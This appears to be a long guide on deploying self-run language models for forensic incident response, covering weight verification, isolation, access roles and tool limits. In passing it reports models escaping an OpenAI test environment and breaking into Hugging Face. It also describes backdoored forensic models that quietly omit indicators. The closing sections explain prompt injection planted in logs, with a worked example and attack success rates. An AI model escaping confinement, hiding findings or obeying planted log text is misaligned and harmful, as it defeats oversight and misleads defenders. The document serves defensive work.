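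Provider monitoring is also useful because a provider can compare activity across accounts and over several weeks, and may notice that someone has stolen a defender's credentials before the defender does. The owner of a self-run model has to do this monitoring alone. Providers also argue that their filters keep powerful tools away from attackers, which benefits everyone, including organisations that never use the models.

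Cisco Talos replies that attackers use other models, and reports that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted ones after providers banned the groups. This weakens the case for filters but doesn't defeat it, because those groups lost access to the strongest models. The danger of misuse is a reason for developers to be careful about what they release, but hardly a reason for defenders to avoid public models, since running a model that anyone can download gives attackers nothing new.

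For most organisations, the sensible choice is to use both vetted hosted access and a local model. Vetted access costs little to set up in advance and offers the strongest models. A modest local model can handle evidence that must stay inside the organisation, and the investigation can continue on it if the provider refuses a request or withdraws access. A state that cannot rely on a foreign provider has more reason to pay for a large model of its own.

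### Government use

The best-documented government deployments use a provider's models. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise in November. This shows that the alliance is willing to depend on a commercial provider for cyber defence, at least in an exercise. The deployment is not sovereign, because OpenAI's government terms still limit what approved users may do.

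Companies also sell governments the means to run their own models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies run Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems, train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The announcement shows that agencies can buy such a system, but not that any has used one to investigate an intrusion.

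Public examples of a government using its own model on a real intrusion are much harder to find, probably in part because agencies have little reason to tell attackers which tools they use. The July investigation at Hugging Face is still a better guide to how a self-run model performs than anything governments have published.

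## Choosing the model and isolating it

An organisation that runs its own forensic model has to obtain an authentic copy, learn its weaknesses, fit it onto the available hardware and stop attackers from using the new server to get into the network. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used, is a useful example because its developer, its users and the US government have all published details about it.

### Downloading the right files

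A responder in a hurry could easily download the wrong model, because several accounts on Hugging Face offer one called GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which is GLM-5.2 compressed to about four bits per weight. Nvidia's is the version Hugging Face ran in July, according to noze. Others come from individual users, who chose different parts of the model to compress. One of these, lukealonso's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, was published with a note that quality checks were still in progress.

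Some lookalikes are malicious. In April 2026, one account uploaded six imitations of popular repositories, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The imitations used the same kind of loader as a fake OpenAI model that stole browser sessions and passwords from people who ran it.

The safest starting point is an exact revision from the developer's own repository. Z.ai's collection page, *GLM-5.2*, shows that the company updated the model's repositories on 2 July, 16 days after release, so two teams using GLM-5.2 may have different files. Hugging Face gives every revision an identifier, and a team that downloads by identifier gets the same files each time.

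After downloading the model, the team computes a digest of each file and compares it with the one the publisher provides. If the publisher's digest comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can change both, so it is better to get the digest from a separate source. A digital signature is stronger evidence because it ties the files to whoever holds the publisher's signing key, though it fails if someone steals the key. The team should keep the digests in the case record so it can later show which model analysed the evidence.

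Compression changes the files, so the digests of Nvidia's version cannot match those of Z.ai's original. Anyone who uses that version has to trust Nvidia's conversion as well as Z.ai's training. The alternative is to download the original and compress it in-house with Nvidia's published tool.

Some older file formats for model weights can hold program code, which runs as soon as someone loads the weights. Z.ai's repository uses Safetensors, a format that holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. But a repository can include custom loading code alongside the weights. The launch command in NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* (2026) includes the option "trust-remote-code", which lets such code run. A cautious team would first try the model without this option and, if the model needs it, read the custom code before letting it run.

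The commands in Nvidia's instructions also download the "latest" build of the server software and any sufficiently recent version of a supporting library, so the same commands may install different versions next month. A forensic team needs to save the exact versions it tested, for security and so that it can repeat an analysis.

### What a matching digest cannot show

A matching digest proves that the team has the file the publisher listed, but it does not show how the model behaves. The model may have picked up faults by accident in training, or someone may have given it a backdoor by training it to behave normally except when a particular phrase or situation appears. A forensic model with a backdoor could leave one group's addresses out of its lists of indicators and do everything else well. Its weights would still match the digest, and nobody could find the backdoor by reading all 744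 billion of them.

Ordinary tests would probably miss it too, unless they happened to include the trigger. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committees had spent seven months collecting documents from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash and hearing classified briefings. They also warned that a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin, so some users may not know they are using a Chinese model.

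The warning is reasonable, but the limits of testing are not evidence that a particular model has a backdoor. Those limits also apply to models from other countries. A developer's nationality may change its motives and the pressure its government can apply, but an American company could also train a backdoor into its model's weights, and the same tests would miss it.

More openness about training would help. On its page for GLM-5.2, Nvidia lists the content, collection and labelling of the training data as "undisclosed", yet answers "yes" to whether all the training datasets have a known provenance. Nvidia may mean only the data it used for compression, but a buyer could easily read the answer as an assurance about the whole model.

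Since nobody can rule out a backdoor, a deployment has to limit the harm one could do. Analysts can check the model's claims against the logs and run important questions through a second model from another developer. Network limits can stop a backdoor from sending evidence out, but they cannot stop the model from omitting something from a report.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The most detailed public evaluation of the model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as a company hosting the model itself would. It did not report searching for backdoors.

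The table shows some of its results, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

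GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but was well behind on long technical tasks. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

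Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 higher, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI responded that the model had scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's result is more convincing because PortBench is private, so its tasks are unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to GLM-5.2 from a responder's point of view, because CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full capability. A responder whose requests the filters block gets much less from those models. The tests also measure attacking and programming, which overlap with forensics, but none involves reconstructing an intrusion from logs.

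In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to continue in ten exploit-building tasks. This suits incident response, where the material is dangerous but the stated purpose is legitimate. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, removing the remaining refusals costs a few thousand dollars in computing. However, the result is effectively a different model, and CAISI did not test any such versions.

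A forensic model also has to resist instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. CAISI hid such instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, and none of the 31 public attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This is a clear improvement on 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* criticised the security of DeepSeek's models. However, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on simulated office data, which is quite different from a disk full of malware.

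Open-weight models have improved since then. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would probably be harder.

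On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly higher than in CAISI's own report. A team choosing between two models should not give much weight to a difference of two or three points.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to the House committee, an American AI developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on exploit building. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, as SemiAnalysis notes, so it should need similar hardware. But its later training was different, so a team that upgrades cannot rely on the earlier results for refusals or hijacking.

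### How much hardware it needs

The weights have to fit into the memory of the processors that run the model, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Z.ai's *GLM-5* page lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights need:

- at 16 bits each, 744 billion × 2 bytes = 1,488 GB
- at 8 bits each, 744 billion × 1 byte = 744 GB
- at 4 bits each, 744 billion × ½ byte = 372 GB

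Nvidia's page and Z.ai's repositories on Hugging Face give 753 billion parameters instead, and SemiAnalysis reports that the files contain exactly 753,329,940,480. That raises the last two figures to about 753 GB and 377 GB. The increase is only about 1%, but it can matter on a machine with little memory to spare.

GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, it selects eight of 256 groups of parameters, called experts. This makes the model faster, but it saves no GPU memory in a normal setup, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

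Real 4-bit files are larger than the calculation suggests. The format stores an extra scaling factor for every 16 weights, and the people who compress a model usually leave its most sensitive parts at 16 bits. Mapika's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* reports a size of 410 GB, and Lorbus's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* reports about 459 GB. Their units may differ too. Mapika puts the uncompressed model at 1.5 TB and Lorbus at 1.37 TB, which is the same amount if Lorbus is counting in binary terabytes. A buyer should check the file sizes in bytes.

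Lorbus designed the 459 GB version for a server with eight 96 GB GPUs, or 768 GB in total. The 8-bit version would take up about 753 GB, leaving only about 15 GB for working memory. The model stores intermediate results there for every token it has read, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the logs and the number of analysts using it at once.

Nvidia's example command sets aside 80% of GPU memory for the weights and these stored results together. On Lorbus's server that would be about 614 GB, leaving roughly 155 GB for the stored results after the weights are loaded. GLM-5.2 can accept up to a million tokens per request, but a team should measure how many requests of that size its own server can handle before offering the model to a shift of analysts.

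The format also limits the choice of hardware. Nvidia lists only its recent Blackwell chips as supported for its 4-bit version. CAISI ran the 8-bit version on both Blackwell chips and the older H200, so an organisation with older GPUs may need the larger 8-bit files and more machines to hold them.

### What compression costs

Compression rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values that four bits can represent, and the scaling factors keep the errors small. Most of these errors have no visible effect, but some can change an answer.

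Nvidia compared its 4-bit version with the 8-bit one on five general tests. The science score fell from 89.5 to 89.4, and the scientific programming score fell from 49.9 to 49.0. The other three scores rose slightly. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so most of these differences are probably due to chance. Mapika's version stayed within about two points of the uncompressed model on school mathematics problems.

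These results suggest that compression does little harm to a model's general ability. One of Nvidia's tests is also fairly close to forensic work, because it measures how well a model finds information in long documents. The 4-bit version scored 70.1 out of 100 and the 8-bit version 69.4. Both fell about 30 points short of a perfect score, so on this evidence compression is a smaller problem than the model's ordinary mistakes.

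Still, none of the five tests used forensic material. Nvidia adjusted the compression using samples of chat, science, mathematics and programming, so the compressed model may have kept those skills better than others. Forensic work often requires a model to copy long, meaningless strings exactly, and a file hash with one wrong character is useless as an indicator. A small loss of precision could make such errors more common without affecting an exam score.

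CAISI's security results don't settle the question for the compressed model either, because CAISI tested the 8-bit version and Hugging Face used the 4-bit version. Before testing, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. A team that plans to use the 4-bit version should run an old or invented case through both versions before an incident and compare the answers. It can rent a larger machine for a day if the case contains no real secrets.

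### Isolating the service

The harness sends its requests to an inference server, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. It is best to run the harness and the server on separate machines. The server then only has to accept connections from the harness and needs no route to the internet or the office network. Which tools the harness offers, and to whom, is a separate decision.

Case files belong on separate storage that the inference server cannot access. The server receives only the passages the harness sends, so an intruder who breaks into the server cannot copy the whole disk image. Separate storage for each case also prevents a search in one investigation from returning a password found in another.

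The server only needs to read the model's weights, so the operator can make them read-only and check their digests whenever the service starts. Without these measures, an intruder could replace the model with an altered copy, and the analysts might not notice.

A firewall should block all outbound traffic by default, including domain name lookups, which attackers can use to smuggle out data in small pieces. An inference server does not need to contact the outside world after installation, so any attempt to do so deserves investigation, even if it turns out to be a program checking for updates. The firewall should record these attempts on another machine, because an intruder who controls the server could delete the server's own logs.

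Evidence can also remain on the server after an analyst has finished with it. Inference servers often keep recently processed text in memory to save time, and some write requests to log files. Running a separate copy of the model for each case would solve this but be very expensive with a model this large. Most teams would do better to restart the server between cases and decide in advance where it may write to disk.

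These limits should hold even if the model behaves badly. The models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, which has far more experience confining models than most victims of an intrusion do.

### Flaws in the server software

Ollama is a popular free program for running language models on one's own machine. According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, a flaw in Ollama let attackers read the program's memory over the network without logging in. The memory could include users' prompts and the server's settings, which sometimes contain passwords and keys. Cyera estimated that the flaw might affect 300,000 servers worldwide.

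For a forensic team, the leaked prompts could have included the stolen credentials and internal logs it had kept away from hosted providers. Hosted services also have flaws, but a large provider has staff dedicated to finding and fixing them. A company that runs its own server has to follow the security news and install the fixes itself.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports a fault in Ollama's code for loading model files, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. A file format that holds no program code is safer than one that does, but the software that reads it can still have a dangerous bug.

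The isolation described above would have kept outsiders from reaching the flaw. It would also have helped against an intruder already inside the network, but only if the server accepted connections only from the harness. Many organisations leave internal services open to every machine on their network, which is particularly risky during an intrusion.

Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 runs on two other programs, SGLang and vLLM, so this flaw did not affect it. Both are also complicated and accept requests over a network, so they need the same isolation and regular updates.

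### Connected enclave or air gap

An organisation can place the whole system in a connected enclave, a closed part of the network with a guarded link to a few approved outside services. The alternative is an air gap, where updates take longer to arrive.

The Ollama flaw shows why slow updates matter. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix came out on 25 February and that Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. A team that waited for a public warning before carrying in an update would have run the faulty version for about ten weeks longer than a team that installed every new version promptly. During that time, the air gap would have kept out internet attackers, but not an insider or an intruder who had reached the isolated network.

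Automatic updates can be risky even on a connected system. NewMaxx also reports unpatched flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows and advises users to turn it off. Whether or not the system is connected, it is safer to download updates on a separate machine, check their digests, test them and then transfer them to the system on a fixed schedule.

Threat intelligence, such as lists of addresses and files known to belong to attackers, goes out of date much faster than software. The model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so it cannot recognise an address that an attacker began using last week. In a connected enclave, the harness can check an online database, but the database's owner then learns which addresses the team is investigating. Visiting the attacker's server directly could warn the attacker.

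Many teams could avoid both problems by importing a full copy of the threat lists every day and searching it locally. This also works with an air gap if someone carries the copy in or the organisation buys equipment that lets data travel only one way. For most companies, a connected enclave with daily imports is enough, as long as the inference server itself has no link to the outside.

With either arrangement, the harness should show the date of the threat list next to every search result. An analyst who finds no match in a three-week-old list has learned very little about an address the attacker registered yesterday.

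## Who may use the model and what its tools may touch

Network isolation keeps outsiders away from a forensic model, but the model's users and the agent that acts for them work inside the perimeter. An organisation has to decide who may open each case and which tools the model may use on it, and enforce those decisions in software.

### A model that rarely refuses

A self-run model has no filters or monitoring to limit what someone can do with a stolen account unless the organisation adds them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 complied with requests to build exploits. That is useful to a responder, but an intruder using the responder's account would get the same help.

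The main danger comes from having the model and the case files in one place. Someone with access to both can ask which stolen passwords may still work, or which flaws nobody has repaired, and get an answer much faster than by reading the files. If the agent's tools also reach live systems, that person can act on the answer immediately.

During an intrusion, the attacker may already have some staff passwords. If the forensic system relies on the company's ordinary login service and the attacker controls that service, the attacker can log in as an investigator. Separate accounts with hardware keys prevent this, but the team has to create them beforehand.

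Outsiders can also gain access through a supplier. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one such group had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. A forensic service should check the user's rights at every request, so that an outsider who knows its address still cannot use it.

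Insiders are harder to stop because they have legitimate access. Angelo Martino worked for an incident response company, negotiating with ransomware gangs for its clients. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, the BlackCat gang paid him for confidential information about five victims' negotiating positions, which helped it extract larger ransoms. He also conspired with two other security professionals to attack other victims with BlackCat's ransomware. In July 2026, a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

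Martino betrayed his own clients, so a rule limiting staff to their own cases would not have stopped him. It could still keep a dishonest employee out of everyone else's cases, which matters more once a model can search all of them in minutes. The same reasoning applies within a case. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* notes that banks give response firms the limits of their cyber-insurance policies, which a gang could use to work out how much to demand. A contractor hired to decode malware does not need to see those limits.

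### Five roles

A forensic deployment needs at least five roles, though one person can sometimes hold two of them.

| Role | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Question the model and search copies of evidence in assigned cases | Open other cases or add tools |
| Case lead | Assign examiners, decide which evidence belongs to the case, review findings | Change the harness or the logs |
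| System administrator | Maintain the model, the harness and the tool list | Read case files or join a case without the lead's consent |
| Log auditor | Read the record of what everyone did, including the administrator | Work on the cases or alter the record |
| Containment authoriser | Approve actions such as isolating a machine | Approve an action based only on their own analysis |

The administrator and the log auditor should always be different people, because an administrator who also controls the logs can misuse the system and delete the traces. Letting an administrator work as an examiner is also risky, because they could add a tool to the list and immediately use it. Requiring the case lead to approve changes to the tool list during an investigation would reduce this risk.

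A company with three security staff cannot assign each of the five roles to a different employee on that team. The case lead could also authorise containment, provided someone else did the analysis, and an outside firm or the company's internal auditors could review the logs.

Administrators remain powerful under any such scheme. METR's *Security*, the documentation for its evaluation system Hawk, acknowledges that whoever controls the service that creates database accounts has as much power over the groups it manages as an administrator of the login system. METR therefore built limits into the database, which allows the service to grant only roles that read data and records every change. If the basic role shared by all readers gains unexpected rights, the system turns off every personal login instead of passing those rights on.

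Turning off every login is a safe response to a configuration error, but it would be a serious problem during an intrusion. A forensic system that does this needs an emergency account, kept offline, whose use immediately alerts the log auditor.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the hospital analyst from the earlier example wants to know where else the maintenance contractor's account logged in that night. She signs in under her own name and opens the case. The harness attaches her identity and the case number to the session. When she asks her question, the model calls the log search tool with the contractor's account name, a set of login records and a time range from midnight to six.

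Before running anything, the harness confirms that the analyst's session is still valid and that the case lead has assigned her to the case. It checks that examiners may use the search tool and that the requested records belong to the case. It then inspects the account name and the time range, because a badly built search tool might treat part of either one as a command.

The check on the records is easy to get wrong because a file path can start in the correct case folder and then lead out of it, for example through "..", which stands for the folder above. The harness has to work out the path's final location before comparing it with the permitted one.

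The harness must also take the person's identity and the case number from the session and ignore anything the model writes about them. Otherwise, the model could open another case by putting a different number in its request.

If the request passes, the harness requests a temporary credential to read the records from a separate service called a credential broker, so it doesn't have to store a permanent password. The credential might allow reading one set of records for five minutes. The harness runs the search and passes the results to the model, but not the credential, so the model cannot repeat the credential in an answer.

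If the model had called a tool to fetch records from the payroll server, which is not part of the case, the harness would have blocked the call and returned a short explanation. The analyst could then ask the case lead to add the server. Blocked calls often have an innocent cause, since investigations spread to new machines, but someone should look at the session if there is a sudden run of them.

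### How a credential broker works

METR documents a broker of this kind. A user who signs in to Hawk receives a token, a signed digital pass that lists the user's groups. The broker checks those groups and exchanges the token for cloud credentials tied to one job, such as a set of evaluations.

The user's token proves what the user may do, but not which job is making the request. If a user has access to many jobs, one job could request another job's files. METR's system therefore has a second token, which the computing cluster issues to each job. When the broker requires both, a job can obtain credentials only for itself.

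A forensic system could apply the same method to cases. An examiner may work on two cases at once, but the agent analysing the first does not need to open the second. If text in the evidence misled the agent into requesting the second case, a token tied to the first would block the request, whereas the examiner's permissions would allow it.

METR leaves the two-token requirement off by default. If a job's token is missing or does not match, the broker logs a warning and may still issue the credentials if the user has sufficient permissions. A team copying the design should enforce the requirement before putting real evidence on the system, because someone may read the warning only after a file has been copied.

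Hawk also lets users who belong to no group use a default set of public models. This is convenient for a research organisation, but a forensic system should not give unassigned users access to any models.

Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft, because a stolen one soon stops working. They do much less against a dishonest examiner, or a thief who has taken over an examiner's session, since either can keep requesting new ones. Limits on how much data one person can retrieve in an hour would help, but they would have to be high because honest investigations also involve a lot of data.

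### Instructions and controls

A limit set in the harness holds no matter what the model writes, because the harness does not run forbidden calls. A limit written only into the prompt, such as an instruction to read only the files of one case, depends on the model following it. A capable model usually will, but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long session or follow contrary text in the evidence, and then nothing stops the forbidden call.

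Valhuntir, called AIIR until spring 2026, is an incident response toolkit that connects an AI model to forensic programs. One version relies mostly on instructions, and the other enforces more of its rules. SANS uses Valhuntir in a course on advanced incident response. AppliedIR's *Releases* lists 0.6.1, dated 16 April 2026, as the newest release at the end of that month.

In the simpler version, Valhuntir Lite, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs forensic programs directly, with written guidance and reminders about handling evidence. AppliedIR's *Valhuntir*, the project's main page, warns that Claude Code "can choose to ignore them". The full version places a gateway, part of the harness, between the model and the tools. The gateway checks who is calling, and the software behind it checks the requested command.

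However, the gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, and Claude Code can also run commands in a terminal. AppliedIR's installer therefore adds a sandbox, which restricts what those commands can change, and rules that protect the case files. But according to AppliedIR's *Security Model*, if Claude Code runs on a different machine from the evidence, it could still use the examiner's remote login to run commands on the forensic workstation, outside the gateway's controls.

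AppliedIR suggests requiring a human action, such as touching a hardware key, for every remote login. A simpler solution is to connect the model through a program that has no terminal and can reach the workstation only through the gateway. AppliedIR also says it did not design Valhuntir to defend against a malicious AI, so the toolkit does not replace isolating a model that may have a backdoor.

### Allowlists and denylists

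An allowlist limits a model to the tools listed, while a denylist lets it use any tool except those listed. Whoever writes either list will forget something. An omission from an allowlist usually means that an analyst cannot run a harmless program and has to ask for it. A dangerous program left off a denylist remains available, and the team may not find out until the model runs it.

Valhuntir uses an allowlist on Windows and a denylist on Linux. On Windows, the model can run only the 31 programs in a catalogue, according to AppliedIR's *User Guide*. The software also blocks more than 20 dangerous programs by name, including the PowerShell command line, even if someone adds one to the catalogue by mistake. For some tools, it fixes the output folder so the model cannot choose to overwrite another file.

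On Linux, the denylist covers programs that erase disks or shut down the machine, as well as netcat, a simple tool for sending data over a network. The model can run any other installed program. Linux also has a catalogue, but AppliedIR uses it to add explanations to the results, not to control access.

A denylist, the more permissive approach, has an advantage for forensic work because an unusual case may need a program that nobody thought to approve in advance. But blocking netcat does not block other programs that can open a network connection. In a well-built deployment, isolation should stop the data from leaving even if one of those programs runs.

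A list of program names is not enough in either case, because permitted programs can have dangerous options. The Linux tool "find" searches for files, but it can also delete them or start another program. Valhuntir blocks those options. It also runs each program without a shell, the command interpreter that would let the model chain commands.

The number of tools is a poor guide to how much a model can do. AppliedIR's *MCP Reference* gives a total of 100 tools with every optional component installed and 73 in the basic configuration. One of those 73 can start almost any program on the Linux workstation, so its permissions matter more than those of many narrower tools combined.

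Some commercial products block tools by default. *Architecture*, the security documentation for Tracecat's security automation product, lists a "default-deny tool policy" alongside human approval and role-based access. Blocking by default is the better starting point for most teams. They can run a few old cases through the system, see which programs the analysts need and allow those before an incident.

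Many more responders will soon face this choice, because SANS is adding the top two agents from its "Find Evil!" contest to the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic software that is downloaded about 60,000 times a year. Yevhen Pervushyn, one of the contest's judges, praised its emphasis on "architectural guardrails". An organisation that installs the new workstation should still find out what the agents can run before giving them evidence.

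### Reading and changing

Tools that only read data need different permissions from tools that change something. In a post reproduced in OffSeq's *What safety boundary would you expect from a local AI incident investigation*, the maintainer of the program Open Investigator proposes giving an AI "an investigation toolbox, not production-changing authority." In its safe mode, the program offers fixed tools for reading evidence such as logs, accounts and running processes. The model has no general command line and cannot isolate a machine, stop a process or disable an account.

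This limit is sensible for a first investigation, when nobody yet knows what is wrong. However, Open Investigator runs on the suspect machine itself, where any program may overwrite evidence in memory and an intruder who controls the machine can falsify what the tools read. Working on a copy avoids further changes to the original, though the copy still contains anything the intruder falsified before the team made it.

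A read-only tool can also do harm. It can expose every password in a case file, and a careless search over months of logs can slow down a server the hospital needs. Read-only access should therefore have limits on which data the model can see and how much it can request at once.

Both the tool and its credential should enforce the read-only rule. If a search tool connects to a database with an account that can also delete records, one programming error could let a deletion through. If the account can only read, the database would reject the deletion.

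Tools that make changes should have separate credentials, and the harness should hold calls to them for approval. Valhuntir protects its evidence folder in a similar way. The model can register files and check their digests, but only a person at a terminal can unlock the folder for writing. A person must also enter a password to approve findings. But AppliedIR designed the toolkit for a single analyst directing the AI, so the person who ran the analysis can also approve it. A larger team should add a second reviewer.

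### Valhuntir in a sovereign deployment

Valhuntir gives each examiner an access token for its gateway. The gateway uses the token to look up the examiner's name and adds it to every tool call, so the model does not decide whose name appears on a search. The tokens are too long to guess in practice, but anyone with a copy can use them. An organisation with sensitive cases would do better to replace them with short-lived tokens that require a hardware key.

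The software handles cases more loosely, because the model can use a tool to list them and switch between them. This is convenient for an analyst working alone but unsuitable where examiners must not see each other's cases. Version 0.6.1 also fixed a fault in how the software updated its stored case number when someone switched cases during a session. A firm with several clients could avoid both problems by giving each case its own installation, with no access to the others' files.

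A Valhuntir deployment is sovereign only if the organisation pairs it with a local model. Valhuntir's gateway allows this because it accepts any compatible client program. With a hosted model, the provider receives the forensic programs' results even if Valhuntir is installed on the organisation's own machines, and AppliedIR warns users to load only data they are willing to send to their AI provider.

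That choice also determines which protections the installer sets up. It sets up the terminal sandbox and file rules only for Claude Code, and gives other clients just the settings they need to connect. A client without a terminal does not need the sandbox, but the organisation would have to build one for any other local agent that can run its own commands.

Even with a local model, Valhuntir must connect to an outside service to write reports, and may need to do so for threat intelligence. A team would have to replace these services or check what they receive. AppliedIR describes the toolkit as a public beta for testing and evaluation, not a finished product for real case data, so for now it is more useful to study as a design than to install during an incident.

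### The Defender Reference Environment

The Cloud Security Alliance has published a draft design for defenders, the Defender Reference Environment. The draft states that nobody has built the design end to end. A team can use it to look for gaps in its own plans, but cannot learn from it how well the parts work together or how much they slow down an investigation.

Problems are likely where one part of the system depends on another. A broker may issue valid credentials for the wrong case because the harness sent an outdated case number, or an examiner may lose access at midnight because the only person who can renew it is asleep. A small system with one read-only search tool and one old case would expose many of these faults before a team added anything that could change a live machine.

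## Evidence written by the attacker

Even an agent with well-chosen limits on its tools has to read the evidence, and the attacker wrote some of it. A login log records whatever username someone typed, even if no such user exists, and a web server's log records the address each visitor requested. An attacker can choose the wording of both, and of filenames, email subjects and comments in a malicious script. Such material is hostile evidence if the attacker may have worded it to mislead the model that reads it.

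A language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text. The harness can label the parts, but the labels are text too, and the model may still follow a sentence in the evidence as if it were an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material that the model will read later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates the technique to 2023, a year after direct prompt injection, in which the person using the model writes the manipulative text.

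Text planted on a web page works only if a model later visits the page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers can reach a model more easily in forensic work, because security systems record hostile traffic by design. An intruder can put an attack and a message to the defender's AI system into the same web request.

### A planted note

Suppose the intruder at the hospital expects an AI system to read the logs. The intruder tries to log in to the billing server and, instead of a username, types a short note that appears to be from the IT department, saying that staff have already checked the server and found it clean. The note stays in the log even though the login fails.

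In a weak design, the harness pastes the log lines directly below the analyst's question, and the agent has permission to close alerts. The model treats the note as a message from a colleague, reports that IT has cleared the server, and closes the alert about the connections every sixty seconds. It also saves this conclusion in memory shared across all cases. An analyst who asks about the server the next day gets the same answer, with no sign of where it came from.

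In a sound design, the harness presents the note as the username in a failed login and labels it as text from an unknown outsider. An ordinary program lists the server's regular connections, and the analyst sees that list beside the model's answer. The model may still report that the server is clean, but it has to cite a log line, and only a person can close the alert. When the analyst opens the cited line, they find the note in the username field of a failed login. This makes the note useful evidence, since few legitimate users would enter a message claiming to be from the IT department as their username.

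### Four kinds of harm

Limits on what an agent may do prevent some of the harm from planted text, but not all of it.

| Harm | Example | Do limits on authority prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong finding | The model reports an infected server as clean | No |
| Unwanted tool call | The model tries to run a command it read in a log | Yes, if the harness blocks the call or holds it for approval |
| Leakage between cases | The agent searches another client's files, or a false note from one case appears in another | Mostly, if each case has its own credentials and memory |
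| False indicator | The model lists a supplier's address as the attacker's, and firewalls block it | Partly, because a person may approve the mistake |

Access controls don't stop a wrong finding, because a misled agent uses the same permissions it needs to read the evidence and report on it. A report that a machine is clean doesn't trigger an approval gate either, because it proposes no action. The hospital's incident lead would never receive a request to isolate the billing server.

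Credentials tied to one case stop the agent from opening another, but they do not help if both cases share a memory. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, warns that a guess in a stored note can later pass for an established fact, and proposes storing each note's status and sources with it and requiring new evidence before anyone upgrades that status. In the experiment, no model tried to upgrade an unsupported note, so the remedy remains largely untested. Keeping a separate memory for each case is simpler, but the system may then miss that the same intruder has attacked two clients.

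False indicators can cause harm beyond the original case, because organisations share lists of hostile addresses. If one hospital mistakenly listed its supplier's address as hostile, other hospitals might block the supplier too. An agent should therefore only draft indicators, and a person should check who owns an address before sharing it.

### Experiments with logs

Pandey and Bhujang planted text in synthetic log entries that recorded attacks, then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious entries. The model never classified a malicious entry as benign when the planted text bluntly commanded it to ignore earlier instructions. When the text falsely claimed to speak for the security staff, the model classified 68% of the malicious entries as benign if it had no defences.

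Summaries were even more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, usually without calling anything benign, so software that looked only for that word would have missed nearly all of these failures. A summary gives the model more freedom than a label because the model has to choose what to mention.

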